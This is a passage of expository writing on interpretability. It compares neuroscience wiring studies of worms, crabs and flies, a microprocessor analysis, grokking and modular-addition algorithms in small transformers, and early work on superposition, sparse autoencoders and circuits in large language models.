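White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) published the first wiring diagram of a whole nervous system, that of a worm about a millimetre long, in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. They cut worms into slices about 50 nanometres thick, photographed them with an electron microscope and traced the nerve fibres, mostly by hand, through about 8,000 prints. They counted 302 neurons, about 5,000 chemical synapses (where one neuron releases a substance that affects another), 600 electrical junctions between neurons and 2,000 junctions with muscles. Emmons (2015) reports in *The beginning of connectomics* that the project took 15 years, and a later check found only one tracing error.

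The diagram explained some behaviour almost at once. One set of motor neurons drives the worm forwards and another backwards. Touch-sensitive cells in the tail connect to the forward circuit and those in the head to the backward one, so the worm moves away from whatever touches it. Researchers confirmed this by killing the touch cells with a laser, after which the worms no longer responded to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair.

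The diagram was much less helpful for the nerve ring, the nearest thing the worm has to a brain. Emmons writes that "no clear circuits were apparent" there, because the neurons are so heavily interconnected that almost any one connects to any other in a few steps. The photographs also don't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. White and colleagues had warned that the diagram probably wouldn't match the working connections exactly, since some chemical messengers travel beyond the synapse.

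Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how far the two differ. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron and recorded the activity of the others in the head. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons in 113 worms, or 66% of the possible pairs. In 1,310 of these pairs, stimulating one neuron changed the other's activity reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

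The team compared the measurements with a simulation based on the wiring diagram, using gene activity to estimate which connections excite and which inhibit. Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly tended to respond more than the rest, but the overall fit was poor. R², the usual measure of fit, is 1 for perfect predictions. Here it was below zero, which is worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Adjusting the strength and sign of every wired connection to match the data improved the fit, but it remained poor.

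Chemical signals that travel outside the direct connections between neurons account for some of the mismatch. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet stimulating it activated three types of neuron that stayed quiet in the simulation. These responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms that have trouble releasing the chemical messengers involved. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way.

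The experiment has limits because the researchers had to immobilise the worms, whose added genes also made them sluggish, and the simulation may have used the wrong timings. However, many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse showed no measurable response, and that discrepancy doesn't depend on the simulation. Later modelling has not resolved the mismatch. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) finds that groups of neurons derived from a wiring-based model differ from groups found in the atlas, although the two sets of neurons don't match well enough for a direct comparison, and the model leaves out signalling beyond the synapse.

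The worm is weaker evidence about neural networks than it may seem, because its wiring diagram omits the strength and sign of the connections and every signal that travels outside them. A neural network's weights give the strength and sign of every connection, and no signals travel by other routes. The nerve ring is a closer parallel. Its neurons are so interconnected that even a perfect list of strengths would not divide the computation into steps a person could follow.

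### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied how much connection strengths matter, using a circuit that controls stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. A pacemaker fires first and inhibits two types of follower. When the inhibition ends, the followers rebound and fire, one type sooner than the other.

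The team simulated a simplified circuit with one pacemaker neuron, two follower neurons and seven synapses. Five or six versions of each neuron gave 150 combinations of neurons, and five or six strengths for each synapse gave 135,000 combinations of synapses. They simulated every pairing of the two, a total of 20,250,000 circuits.

About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. The researchers then required 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, to fall within the normal range for lobsters, based on recordings from 99 animals. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. These circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum tested. The paper shows two circuits that have almost identical rhythms even though every strength it compares differs at least threefold. Circuits with identical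 synapses could also behave quite differently if their neurons had different properties, so wiring and synaptic strengths were not enough to determine the rhythm.

Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that real animals also vary, with two- to sixfold differences between individuals in many of the quantities that matter. Crabs' rhythms cope well with large changes in temperature and acidity, but they break down under extreme conditions, which reveals the hidden differences. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes simulated circuits selected for closely matched timing, in which seven of the 15 parameters still ranged over more than 94% of their allowed values.

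These circuits resemble the chess engines that chose the same moves in every position they had learned from and played differently elsewhere. A circuit's normal rhythm isn't enough to work out its parameters or how it will respond to stress. But the results also suggest that some explanations shouldn't be framed in terms of parameters. A short account of a pacemaker that inhibits two followers, one of which recovers sooner, probably fits a great many of the successful circuits. Explaining why one crab's rhythm crashed at a particular temperature would require that crab's parameter values. This fits Rumana's distinction between explaining a type of behaviour and explaining a single event.

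### A fly's brain and the models built on it

In 2024, researchers assembled the connectome of the adult fruit fly's central brain, which has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, expects that neuroscientists will often know far more about a nervous system's structure than its function. Many studies will therefore start from the wiring and try to predict the function.

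*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024) describes a simulation of the whole fly brain that uses its wiring and very little else. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The chemical a neuron releases determines whether it excites or inhibits others. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to these tastes and are needed to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons in the feeding region would make motor neurons fire, and the team confirmed this by using light to activate those neurons in real flies.

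Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used both a connectome and a task to build a model of the fly's motion-detecting pathways. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome gave the number of synapses between neurons but not the strength of a single synapse or how quickly each neuron reacts. The team assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, which reduced the unknowns to 734 numbers. They then used gradient descent to set these numbers so that the model could detect motion in video clips. They didn't use any recordings of neural activity to build the model.

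They trained 50 such models and compared the ten that did the task best with findings from 26 published studies. Together, these ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 types of neuron prefers light or dark. They also predicted that neurons called T4 and T5 detect the direction of moving edges, T4 for bright edges and T5 for dark ones. Both the wiring and the task mattered. Models with the right wiring but random settings predicted preferences for light or dark but were poor at predicting direction. Models trained on the task did poorly overall if they had only a coarse diagram of which types of neuron connect to which.

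The researchers also found a mechanism in the trained models. A T4 neuron that prefers upward motion receives fast excitation from the centre of its field of view and slower inhibition from above. A bright edge moving up reaches the centre first, so the neuron responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down triggers the inhibition first, but because the inhibition is slower, it arrives at about the same time as the excitation and weakens the response. This explanation is short and easy to follow, although the model behind it has more than a million connections.

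Models with the same wiring and the same task could still use different mechanisms. In one group of the 50 models, this type of T4 neuron preferred upward motion, as it does in real flies. In a second group it preferred downward motion, and in a third it had no preference. The groups' average errors on the task differed by only about 1%. In the second group, two types of input neuron had also swapped their preferences for light and dark. When the researchers selected the models that agreed with recordings from T4 neurons, the two input types in those models also had the right preferences.

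These studies are good evidence that wiring can reveal a great deal when researchers combine it with simple assumptions, but people can still disagree about what the same connectome implies. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) notes that other researchers found short paths between almost any two neurons, which suggests that signals spread across the brain. Its own model suggests instead that small groups of neurons work largely independently. The paper concludes that only experiments that disturb the neurons can settle how far signals travel.

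After predicting the activity of the fly's neurons, the researchers analysed their model and found the steps by which it detects motion. That analysis is the more useful lesson for artificial networks, where predicting each neuron's activity would be no achievement.

### Neuroscience on a computer chip

Nobody has a complete explanation of any of these animals to check the methods against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried neuroscientists' methods on a system that engineers do understand. They chose the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and Commodore 64 and is virtually identical to the processor in Atari's early games console. Other researchers had made an exact simulation possible by dissolving the chip's casing in acid, photographing the circuitry and working out how its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) connect.

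The simulated chip ran the first ten seconds of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor and the voltage on every wire, far more than anyone can record in a brain. They also knew what a good explanation would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. Decoding switches on parts such as the registers, which hold numbers, and the arithmetic unit, which adds them. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

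They first tried lesions, the equivalent of ablations in a neural network. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. The damage made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. (These figures add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

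None of the 186 transistors specialises in a game, though someone who knew nothing about chips might conclude that some were "Donkey Kong transistors". Each helps with a simple operation, such as adding two digits, that one game happened to need and the others didn't, at least before the first frame. The causal finding was correct, but it described the transistor's role at the wrong level, and it would probably not hold for a different set of games.

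The other methods had similar problems:

- **Connections.** An algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections found several types of transistor, although the chip has only one physical type. The groups reflected real differences in how the transistors were wired, but they didn't reveal how the processor works.
- **Responses.** Some transistors switched more often after pixels of a particular brightness, much as neurons in the visual system can respond to particular images. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they illustrated had no direct role in setting brightness.
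- **Rhythms.** The average activity in different regions looked like brain waves, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation.
- **Influence between regions.** A statistical test called Granger causality, which asks whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another, correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps results. In *Pitfall*, it missed the influence in the other direction.
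- **Shared patterns.** A method that summarises the activity of all the transistors as six patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both are real, but neither explains much about how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording accept that one should be sceptical about generalising from chips to brains, because a small team designed the chip and it has no plasticity to compensate for damage. But they point out that the chip should be easier to study than a brain in many ways, since it is small, deterministic and fully accessible. Their test was also harsher than necessary, because starting a game involves many operations at once. They suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single calculation, and that someone who knew chips contain adders could have searched for one. Neural network researchers can use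 both strategies, and Olah's team did something similar with its artificial curves.

The engineers who designed the chip specified its adders and registers themselves, so their knowledge of the design includes Marr's middle level. The builders of a neural network leave that level to training, so the fact that people built and understand the chip supports Guest and colleagues less than it might seem to. Even a complete understanding of the chip wouldn't explain when barrels roll in *Donkey Kong*, because the rules for that are in the game's program.

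### What corresponds to what

Brains have no engineers, but evolution and plasticity together shape a brain much as design shapes a neural network. Plasticity is the way experience changes the connections between neurons. Evolution shaped the genes that build an animal's brain and set its rules for plasticity.

| Neural network | Brain |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Anatomy that grows under the control of genes |
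| Rule for adjusting weights | Rules of plasticity |
| Training data | The animal's experience |
| Trained weights | Strengths of connections and properties of neurons |
| Learned algorithm | Steps by which the brain turns what it senses into behaviour |

Genes hold too little information to list every connection in a large brain. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* puts the information in human DNA at no more than 6 billion bits. White and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 10 billion neurons in the cerebellum, one part of a vertebrate's brain, each with many thousands of synaptic contacts. That makes tens of trillions of contacts, or thousands for every bit of DNA. Genes must therefore rely largely on general rules for growth and learning, as training code does.

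The analogy supports the view that knowing the design does not explain the algorithm. A biologist may know that natural selection favours worms that find food, and how their neurons grow, without knowing how the worm's nervous system controls when it turns. Emmons says that these turns appear random but become more likely when conditions get worse, and that researchers are still studying how the neurons produce them.

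The correspondence is less exact for animals that learn little. The worm's nervous system has almost the same structure in every individual, so evolution must have determined much of what training determines in a network. In an animal that learns a lot, evolution's role is more like the engineer's, and the animal's lifetime is more like the training run.

### Where the comparison fails

The most obvious difference is that engineers can read or change any number in a network and rerun it exactly, whereas Randi and colleagues needed 113 worms to cover two-thirds of the neuron pairs in the head, and the same stimulation didn't always produce the same response. This access supports the view that researchers can work out what networks do, because they can test an explanation as often as they like. It gives less support to the view that networks are already understood, since Jonas and Kording had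 nearly perfect access to the chip and still got misleading results.

People also know a network's learning rule, whereas researchers are still studying the brain's. This favours the view of Guest and colleagues, and also that of Lillicrap and Kording, who advise neuroscientists to concentrate on how brains learn. But Lappalainen and colleagues used the same wiring, task and learning rule for all 50 of their models, and some neurons preferred opposite directions of motion in different models.

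Nobody built a brain for a stated purpose, so the fly researchers had to choose motion detection as a plausible task for the circuit, but the builders of a neural network know its objective. This supports Guest and colleagues' argument at Marr's top level, which concerns what a system computes and why. Knowing the objective is more helpful for understanding a network trained only to detect motion than for understanding a language model.

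The difference in size supports the pessimists' view, since DeepSeek-V4 has about 32,000 times as many weights as the fly's central brain has connections. Brains may also have structure that makes them easier to explain. Lappalainen and colleagues could describe more than a million connections with 734 unknown numbers because flies have recognisable types of neuron arranged in a repeating pattern. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* likewise suggests that if brains are strongly modular, meaning that they divide into fairly separate parts, they might be easier to understand than artificial networks.

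Most biological circuits are also sparse, meaning that each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others. Lappalainen and colleagues tested whether sparsity matters by training small networks to recognise handwritten digits and then trying to reconstruct their activity from a map of their connections. The typical correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. When the researchers added estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the network was. Dense wiring is therefore a serious obstacle for someone who has only a map, but people who study artificial networks also have the exact connection strengths.

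Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, distinguish two reasons why trained networks are hard to understand. Training doesn't supply an explanation, and any explanation we find may not be simple. Better access to a network makes the search easier, but it can't make a complicated algorithm simple. We can't infer much from brains about how simple the algorithms of large language models will be, because the circuits neuroscientists explain best tend to do fairly simple things, such as moving a worm away from a touch or detecting which way an edge is moving.

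## A small network whose algorithm has been worked out

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. On a twelve-hour clock, a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because 10 + 3 = 13 and dividing 13 by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do this on a clock with 113 hours and worked out from its weights how it found the answers. Their explanation is still one of the most complete of a trained network, although later researchers have revised part of it.

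### Sudden success on unseen sums

The network reads two numbers and an equals sign and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. It first converts each of these three tokens into a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding. An attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, then brings information about both numbers to the position of the equals sign. A layer of 512 ReLU units processes the result, and a final set of weights turns their activations into scores. The network has a little over 200,000 weights.

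There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the team trained the network on 30% of them. After about 1,400 passes through this training set, the network had memorised it but still did badly on the other sums. At around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on those other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late, sudden improvement grokking, after a science-fiction word for deep understanding. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, one researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation.

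The people who built this network knew more about it than anyone knows about a language model. They knew the architecture, the training data and every weight. They also knew the target function, so they could list the right answer to all 12,769 possible inputs. They still didn't know how the network computed those answers. It might have added the numbers and subtracted 113 when the total was too large, as a person would, or it might have counted up from the first number, since both methods give the same answers.

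Grokking rules out a memorised table, because the table would have no answers for the 70% of sums left out of training. This network, at least, does more than store data, contrary to Guest and colleagues' claim.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds by combining angles. The numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is the number of hours on the clock, can be spaced evenly around a circle so that each has an angle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The network doesn't have to subtract p when the total reaches p or more, because a full turn leads back to the start.

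The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. For a number a, these are cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers go around the circle before they return to the start. The embedding supplies these values for both inputs, a and b. The next layers then combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

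cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network now has the coordinates of the sum and must convert them back into a number. It does this by giving each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score. For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the network can store in its output weights.

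Take 3 + 6 on a clock with seven hours, using a frequency of 1. Each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 has a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of 0.43, and 6 has a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of −0.78. The identities give

cosine of the sum: (−0.90 × 0.62) − (0.43 × −0.78) = −0.22

sine of the sum: (0.43 × 0.62) + (−0.90 × −0.78) = 0.97

The scores for the seven possible answers are then:

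| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The highest score goes to 2, which is correct because 3 + 6 = 9 and 9 − 7 = 2.

### Why one circle is not enough

On the seven-hour clock, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than its neighbours. With 113 hours, the points are much closer together, so the neighbours score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. A little noise in the network's arithmetic could then give a wrong answer the highest score.

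Changing the frequency only changes which wrong answers score close to the right one. At frequency 14, numbers 8 apart are next to each other on the circle, because 8 × 14 = 112, which is one step short of a full turn of 113. An answer that is wrong by 8 therefore scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer is almost opposite the right one and scores −0.990.

The network adds up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, would score about 2.59. The right answer's lead would then be nearly half of its score, compared with less than 0.2% for a single frequency.

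### Evidence from the weights

The researchers first noticed that the network's internal values rose and fell regularly as the inputs changed. They used a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, to see which frequencies the embeddings contained. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were substantially present, and later parts of the network significantly used only five of those. The weights leading to the output consisted almost entirely of the sines and cosines of those five. For each of 433 of the 512 ReLU units, a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activation.

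The researchers then used ablations to test whether the network relied on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was probably noise. When the researchers instead removed the directions in the ReLU layer that carry the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

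The rotation formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores, and all but a few dozen units closely follow a single frequency. Replacing the 433 well-explained units with formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

The team also trained four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights. All four used rotation, but with other frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. So even if you knew that this design leads to rotation, you would have to look inside a particular network to learn which frequencies it uses.

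### What happened before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could go back through the training run and track how it had formed. They measured the loss in two new ways. Restricted loss keeps only the five important frequencies in the scores, so it falls as rotation starts to work. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and tests the network on its training sums. This should disrupt rotation but not a memorised table, because the table's information is spread over many frequencies.

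From about 1,400 to 9,400 passes, the ordinary training and test losses barely changed. Over the same period, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which means the network was gradually replacing memorised answers with answers computed by rotation. The sudden improvement on unseen sums came between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as what was left of the memorised solution disappeared.

The researchers attribute this cleanup to weight decay, a part of the training rule that constantly shrinks the weights and so favours solutions with small weights. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, their networks never generalised. Networks trained on at least 60% of the sums generalised straight away.

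These measurements explain the jump only in hindsight, because the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track. They say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change in architecture seemed to produce a different algorithm. They compared networks that added numbers on a 59-hour clock, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight. The rotation method needs products of sines and cosines, which ordinary attention can compute because it can multiply one value by another, whereas fixed attention can only add.

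The network with fixed attention also places the numbers on circles, but it takes the midpoint between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which thin slice of the circle contains the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza because of these slices, and they call the rotation method the Clock.

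The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite, so the network must double the angle. ReLU units can do this approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for any angle t, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second part is the Clock's score. The first part reduces that score when the two inputs are far apart on the circle. For 3 + 6 on the seven-hour clock, the first part equals 0.22, so the right answer still scores highest, but its lead drops from 0.38 to 0.08. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the network can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Using several circles helps, because inputs that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. The fixed-attention network got 32.8%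 of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this network's scores, while the Clock formula explained 75%. When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed fixed attention into ordinary attention, networks switched quite sharply from one pattern to the other, at a point that depended on the network's width. Some networks seemed to use both methods at once.

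A less famous result in the same paper is a bigger problem for the hope of a single explanation. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and at most 12% of the deeper ones, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or twisted curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of those algorithms for later work.

### One algorithm or several

Two papers from 2025 dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different. One of them, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, examines the inputs to the ReLU units in Zhong and colleagues' original networks. In both networks, the inputs to a group of units with the same frequency formed a flat disc, as they should if the network adds the two points. This disc had been thought to occur only in the Pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same similarity,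 and the paper concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

This revises the middle of Nanda and colleagues' explanation. The circles, the frequencies and the final scoring formula still hold, but the products of sines and cosines seem to appear later than they thought. The formula they fitted to each unit allowed both single waves and products of waves, so a good fit didn't show which of the two the unit mainly received.

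*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general description that covers both methods. It starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7, it must be one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves 10 when divided by 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

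The theorem requires a clock size that splits into factors, as 91 does, but 113 is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with approximate groups. At frequency 14, for example, a unit that responds to the right answer also responds to answers 8 or 16 away, since they are close on the circle. Each frequency gives a different group, and the right answer is the one that gets a strong response at every frequency.

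Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the clock size, which matches their experiments. They could also replace the units in networks of up to four layers with simple wave formulas without losing accuracy. On a clock with 66 hours, which isn't a prime number, networks tended to use the exact groups that the theorem uses. But the researchers don't know why networks with trainable embeddings need so few frequencies when some simpler networks use every one available, or how many units each frequency requires.

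Whether this makes the Clock and the Pizza one algorithm depends on how much detail an algorithm includes. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a network of connections in the same order but store their lists differently. A functional explanation could treat the two as the same, but a mechanistic explanation would have to distinguish them if they compute the sum by different steps.

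Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, suggest that whether two networks use the same algorithm can be a matter of degree. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. When they compared the networks' internal activity, the average similarity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

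### Two explanations of the same networks

The Clock and the Pizza came from networks with different attention. In another dispute, researchers used the same architecture and task but reached different explanations. The task was to combine two rearrangements of five or six objects, for instance by swapping the first two and then reversing the whole row. Mathematicians call this group multiplication, and modular addition is a simpler example of it.

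Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda had extended the rotation idea to this task in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). In their account, the network stores each rearrangement as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices. Part of their evidence was that the network's scores correlated with the ones this method would produce.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case involving single numbers. They argue that the network sorts rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that put object 5 first. A typical unit receives one number from each input, and the two numbers cancel exactly when the combined rearrangement belongs to the unit's set. With five objects there are 25 facts of the form "this object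 is in that position", and together they identify any of the 120 rearrangements. They also proved that this method would produce the correlation that had seemed to be evidence of matrix multiplication.

The researchers tested their account by making changes whose effects it predicts. Reversing the sign of both inputs to the units should not affect accuracy, because the numbers would still cancel, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Reversing the sign of only one should greatly reduce accuracy, and it fell to 0%.

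Their most striking prediction from the coset account was that replacing the ReLU with an absolute value would help, although the network never trained that way. The ReLU turns every negative total into zero, which hides some of the cases where the numbers fail to cancel, and the network needs extra units to make up for this. When they made this change, the loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

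Stander and colleagues have the better evidence, but it took them a lot of work to find out why the two teams disagreed. Chughtai and colleagues had also run ablations, and the results mostly fitted both explanations. To choose between the explanations, researchers need experiments where each predicts a different result.

### What made the problem tractable

Stander and colleagues list several advantages they had over people who study real-world models. Their network was small, they could test it on every possible input, and mathematicians had already studied the task in depth. The same was true of modular addition. Fourier analysis is the natural tool for anything that wraps around a circle, so the researchers had the mathematics to describe the algorithm before they found it.

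Modular multiplication shows that how simple a network's algorithm looks can depend on the mathematics used to analyze it. Networks learn this task too, but earlier researchers found that they seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains that those researchers had used the version of Fourier analysis that suits addition. With the version for multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out, and the network can be seen to convert multiplication into addition.

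The seven-hour clock is again small enough to check by hand. The powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave remainders of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 when divided by 7, so 2 corresponds to the exponent 2, and 6 to the exponent 3. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding the exponents to get 5 and looking up the remainder for 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5.

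Nobody has comparable mathematics for choosing a rhyme or summarising a contract, or can list every prompt a language model might receive. The 200,000 weights reduce to a few lines of trigonometry, as Lillicrap and Kording would expect for a task with a single rule, but a model that has learned many facts and exceptions may not reduce to anything so short.

Nanda and colleagues add that larger models use more and larger circuits to solve much harder tasks. Their analysis of a network trained on one task took a great deal of manual work, and their measures of progress apply only to that task. In a language model, a researcher who wants to explain addition must first find the parts that do it among all the others.

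## What has been explained inside large language models

The obvious way to find the parts of a language model that do addition, or anything else, is to examine one neuron at a time. In a transformer, attention layers alternate with layers of units like the 512 in the modular addition network, and researchers usually call only these units "neurons". The largest version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, has about 1.3 million of them. In principle, someone could label each neuron by collecting the text that makes it fire. Researchers who tried this found that many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and they spent years building tools to get around the problem. In late 2026, some of them argued that the problem had always been less serious than they had thought.

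### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. An image network might have features for curves or dogs' ears, and a language model might have features for French text or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Networks don't always use the simplest arrangement, which would be one neuron for each feature. In InceptionV1, the image network whose curve detectors Olah's team rebuilt by hand, the team found a neuron that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. They called it polysemantic, meaning that it appeared to have several unrelated meanings.

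The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Astral Codex Ten gives a simple example in which each pair of neurons represents one concept. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so this gives no advantage, but four neurons form six pairs and a thousand form 499,500.

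The drawback is that features can collide. Suppose neurons 3 and 4 together mean "lamp" and neurons 2 and 4 mean "shoe". A cat under a lamp turns on all four neurons, and so does a shoe on a chair, so the network can't distinguish the two scenes. The scheme works only if most features are absent most of the time, which is plausible for language, since any one sentence involves very few of a model's features.

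Superposition is one possible explanation of polysemantic neurons, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes others. For example, a cat might raise the activation of two neurons by 1, while a car raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The first neuron then responds to both cats and cars, even though there are as many neurons as features. Half the sum of the activations gives the exact amount of "cat", and half the difference gives that of "car", so the features don't interfere with each other, although neither lines up with a single neuron.

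### Sparse autoencoders

If features are spread over combinations of neurons, researchers need a way to recover them. The usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. Its first half turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers. Its second half multiplies each number by a fixed pattern of neurons and adds up the results. In a common version, training tries to minimise

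(squared error in the rebuilt activations) + λ × (sum of the numbers in the list)

None of the numbers can be negative, and λ sets how strongly training favours a list that is mostly zeros.

In the four-neuron example, suppose the activations are 3, 5, 2 and 0. A good autoencoder would report 3 for "cat" and 2 for "bread", because

3 × (1, 1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 1, 0) = (3, 5, 2, 0)

The other four features would be zero. A person or another model has to come up with labels such as "cat" and "bread" by looking at what activates each feature, because the autoencoder doesn't supply them.

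By the middle of 2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers could extract features in this way from models with billions of weights. Anthropic's best-known example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers set the feature's value far above normal, the chatbot began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good causal evidence that the feature represents something related to the bridge, but it doesn't show what the model normally uses the feature for.

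Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in that model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more. By those figures, researchers had found about 3% of them. The total is a guess, and it depends on how finely features are divided. A longer list might have separate features for the bridge in fog and the bridge at sunset, which would raise the count without any change in the model.

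When researchers replace a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model gets worse at predicting text, because the reconstruction leaves something out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, used a harsher measure of this damage, based on training compute, and estimated that one such replacement at one layer usually made a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The rise in loss may look small, at only a fraction of a unit, but a model that is already good needs a great deal of training to lower its loss by that much.

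### From features to a circuit

To explain a capability, researchers need to know both which features a model has and how those features affect one another. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a simple two-step inference in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test whether the model had instead memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features. The model then answered "Sacramento", which a direct link would not have produced.

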